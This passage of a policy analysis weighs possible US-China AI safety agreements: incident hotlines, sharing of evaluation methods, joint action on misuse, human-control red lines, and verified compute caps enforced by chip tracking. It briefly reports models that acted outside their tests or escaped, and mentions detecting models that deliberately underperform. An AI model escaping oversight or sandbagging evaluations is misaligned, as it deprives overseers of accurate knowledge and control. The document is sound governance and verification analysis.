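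| Verified limit on training or release | Cap training or hold models back, and accept checks | Human control, and an end to the American lead | Preventing catastrophe in advance | Where its chips are and what they do | Inspectors, chip records, satellites and whistleblowers |

### Incident warning

The two governments have already agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, so they mainly have to settle the details. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's security centre asks for named departments on each side, rules on which incidents require a warning, and regular meetings between officials and technical experts.

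In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun says that such a system does not depend on strategic trust, because the two countries would only be acknowledging that both are vulnerable. It does not depend on shared priorities either, because the same alert could serve both a Chinese emergency planner, who wants early warning of anything sudden and dangerous, and someone focused on frontier risk, who wants to know if a model has escaped.

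It is less certain that either side would answer a call. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two sides could readily build a warning system but might not use it effectively.

It would help if Chinese and American officials practised communicating before an AI crisis. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, expects little from the current talks but wants the two governments to build channels before the risks get harder to ignore. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, similarly want regular contact in place before a crisis. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test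 messages around the clock. Chinese and American officials could do the same to find a broken channel before they needed it, though a government could answer every test and still conceal a real incident.

Lim and Kok also point out that the proposal gave private companies no role, although companies usually learn of incidents first. According to Welch, the models that acted outside their tests in 2026 included Google's Gemini, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A government can pass on only what its companies tell it, so the channel would work much better if both countries required developers to report escapes that hurt nobody.

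### Exchange of testing methods

Under this agreement, each side would explain how it tests what a model can do and whether the model's safeguards work. This is risky because some of this knowledge also helps to build better models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work could speed up AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

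They found verification research and writing common protocols the least risky. Protocols mostly put into writing what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident or how to protect a model's weights. Evaluations were harder because testing the limits of a model's abilities requires techniques for drawing out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, raised models' scores on many tests, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models. Tests of cyberattacks can also reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its own networks.

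Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the US-China AI Dialogue to cover best practices for testing models before release, which could include both topics that are safe to share and sensitive ones. The two governments could start with how to report tests, check that scores are reliable, and detect models that deliberately underperform, while keeping dangerous test questions and their best techniques private. But Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each topic, and the safest topics to share may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

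Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026, identifies a more practical obstacle, which is that in both countries the people who know how to test models are not the people with authority over them. CAISI, the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI, works with the leading companies under voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks but has no power to block a model. The internet regulator has that power but does not specialise in frontier risks. The foreign ministry, which often speaks for China abroad, cannot direct either body.

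Asia Society blames this gap for the end of the 2024 Geneva talks, led by diplomats and White House generalists. It expects the new process to take at least one or two years.

The lack of a clearly responsible agency is a real obstacle to comparing tests, but it may partly reflect governments' weak interest in doing so. When the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, it used export-control law, although no agency was clearly in charge of such decisions. Governments that badly wanted to compare tests could probably find officials to do it.

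Access to models is a harder problem. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model properly without using it, and Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Americans have less need to ask for access because they can already download and test the leading Chinese models.

Some former American officials see talks as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said that talking is how Washington learns where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed, and she warned against losing the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This is a good argument for persuading American hawks to accept talks, but it also gives Chinese officials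 a reason to say very little in them.

### Joint action against misuse by third parties

Neither government wants a terrorist group to make a virus or a criminal gang to shut down a hospital. Asia Society recommends starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the most promising subject for technical exchange. Each side could require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders and AI developers to block requests for help with weapons, and could share the names of people who try to evade these measures. This work would fit under public security in China and catastrophic risk in the West. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the two governments have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, which is a precedent in a related field.

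Biology is probably an easier place to start than cyberattacks. Washington accuses the Chinese state of hacking American infrastructure, so each side would suspect the other when discussing cyberattacks. An agreement limited to criminals would avoid that dispute, but investigators often cannot tell at first whether an attacker works for a government.

Two of China's domestic priorities could also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing encourages developers to publish their models' weights, but a serious agreement would require China to hold back any that would give real help in building a weapon. Beijing might also want "misuse" to include political rumours, which its security minister ranks as the leading AI risk. An American company that helped to identify who wrote such rumours could be handing dissidents to the police. To avoid this, negotiators could list the acts they mean, such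 as making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, and leave out general terms like "harmful content".

Governments would notice a breach gradually, as requests for help went unanswered. They would also have to decide how much detail to include in each request, because a precise warning about a group can reveal who was eavesdropping on the group.

### Agreed red lines

A red line is a promise never to do something, whatever the advantage. The pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is one, and the understanding on military operations that Bessent described after Shenzhen may become another. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said competition over AI would not affect that understanding. This is believable because neither government wants a machine to start a war by itself, but we can't infer from it whether either would give up an advantage to keep a promise.

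Human control is the most obvious subject for another red line, since both Chinese leaders and Western safety researchers ask for it. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted in MIRI's memo. The two governments could require every developer of a frontier model to maintain a working shutdown mechanism and test that mechanism regularly. Such a rule would reveal little about how a model works and would place little burden on companies, at least until one wanted to run a system that it could not safely switch off.

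An agreement on "human control" would need precise wording, because the phrase can mean that operators can stop a model or that the Chinese Communist Party can control what people read. Requiring that operators be able to shut a model down would avoid the second meaning. A promise not to build models with some dangerous capability would need a reliable test for that capability, which neither country has yet.

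Either government could break most red lines in secret. Nobody outside a military command can see whether a person or a program made a decision, and a company could show inspectors a stop button it had never connected. Even so, an unverified promise gives cautious officials an argument to use at home and makes an open violation more embarrassing.

### A verified limit on training or release

The most demanding proposal comes from MIRI, the American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

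- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier.

People could go on using existing models, and a country can do a lot to spread AI with those, as AI Plus intends. But the cap is lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, so Chinese developers would have to stop training models of the kind they were already building in 2025.

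Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and everyone would go without some useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race is likely to end in human extinction, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. Some American company leaders have moved a little in their direction. According to the German Marshall Fund, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have supported Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Pacing is much less than a halt, and President Trump has rejected even that.

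Inspectors would have to watch the chips that governments declare, track new ones and find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats the hidden chips as the weak point. Tracking new chips is feasible for now because few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced processors. Tracking would become harder if China built its own supply chain.

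Hidden chips can be detected mainly by their heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooler as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one near the upper end would be difficult. They also estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner.

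How much this matters depends on the cap. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, a hidden site would need roughly this long to break a limit:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Cap of 10^24 operations | Cap of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
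| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9 to 10 months |

Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use the higher cap. Satellites and chip records might be enough to enforce it, since a violator would need a very large site for most of a year. But it would allow models above California's frontier-model threshold, which many people who want a halt would consider too dangerous. MIRI's lower cap would reduce the danger more, but a violator could exceed it in a weekend, in a building that satellites might miss. Any cap would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

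Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller numbers. The two researchers also did not examine how the United States and China would check each other.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the people-based checks fairly soon, but a determined cheat could probably get around the equipment-based ones until engineers develop them much further.

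China's coal mines show why one kind of check would not be enough. A data centre manager could try tricks like the moved sensors at Yangjiazhai or the lookout at Liushenyu, and employees in China have few safe ways to report a manager, especially to foreigners. The regulators' remedy for the mines was to compare records of people, coal and electricity. The six checks follow the same logic, because it is hard to falsify several unrelated records so that they still agree.

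Governments can also act now to keep future inspections possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where no government would want to admit foreign inspectors.

In a less ambitious agreement, both governments could promise that no frontier model would reach the public until testers in its home country had checked whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. China already has the legal power to require this through model filing. The United States has a voluntary process, set up in June 2026, that gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release. Releases are public, so an early one would be obvious, but a careless or dishonest test could go unnoticed. Like Chinese filing, the rule would not cover models that companies use only internally.

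### Containment and cheating

Many in China suspect that safety talks are a way to hold their country back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned of this before the September talks. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, takes the fear seriously because Washington has already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls.

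There is little reason for the suspicion in the case of an incident channel, which does not restrict anyone, but much more in the case of a verified limit. An international body that tracked every AI chip and kept chips away from outsiders would be much like the American export controls, except that China would have agreed to them. Most of the companies it would depend on are also in the United States or friendly countries, which could cut China off if the agreement collapsed.

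Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks entirely separate from trade, so that neither government can exchange promises about catastrophe for tariff cuts or chips. The talks would aim to show each side what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without requiring trust. This is sensible for agreements on warnings, testing methods and third parties, since a trade dispute should not close an emergency line. It cannot work for a limit on training, because that agreement would control chips. In that case, linking safety and trade might even help both. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how a buyer used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then get chips in return for accepting checks on them.

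Some Americans, in turn, suspect that China would sign an agreement and not comply. They can point to September 2015, when Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The thefts seemed to decline for a while, but in 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. Beijing denied such accusations. The mining scandals add a different worry, because local managers cheated even though the central government plainly wanted them to obey.

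The harm Chinese cheating would do to the United States depends on the agreement. If China failed to report an incident, Washington would be about as badly informed as it is now. But China could gain a decisive lead if it secretly trained a much more powerful model while American companies obeyed a cap. The sceptics therefore have a very strong case against an unverified limit on training, but a weak one against easier agreements such as incident reporting.

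Chinese officials also have reason to doubt American promises. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and the Geneva AI talks did not continue under the next president.

### A treaty between governments that wanted different things

Nuclear testing suggests that two governments can agree to limit a technology even if they want different things from the limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end testing altogether and suspended Soviet tests for a year and a half. President Ronald Reagan wanted to keep testing and would not ratify the treaty without better verification. His government also said the Soviets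 had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves unusually well, which made explosions there look larger from abroad than they were.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists bring instruments to their test sites and measure a nuclear explosion, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. Bucknall and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as technical cooperation that helped arms control. The two governments later agreed on new rules for checking tests, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990.

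Moscow and Washington agreed on a numerical limit for nuclear tests and on how to measure it, without settling their disagreement about its purpose. Moscow could regard the limit as a step towards a complete ban, and Washington could regard it as a way to keep testing under rules it could check. Governments can therefore reach an agreement without shared priorities. But in this case both governments also feared nuclear war, and neither Washington nor Beijing yet fears AI as much.

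Other differences make AI training harder to limit than nuclear tests. Seismographs can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but nothing comparable detects a training run. The cap on nuclear tests also constrained the superpowers very little, since they could still develop new weapons below 150 kilotons, whereas a low cap on training would stop the best developers in both China and the United States. And the treaty took 16 years to come into force, which is longer than large language models have existed.

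The experiment may therefore be a better example to follow than the treaty. American and Chinese engineers could attach monitoring devices to a small group of chips in each country, train an unimportant model, and take turns trying to evade the monitoring. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and adversarial tests of verification equipment, though not specifically for a joint US-Chinese trial. The two governments could run such a trial before agreeing on any limit, and each would learn how far it could rely on the equipment.
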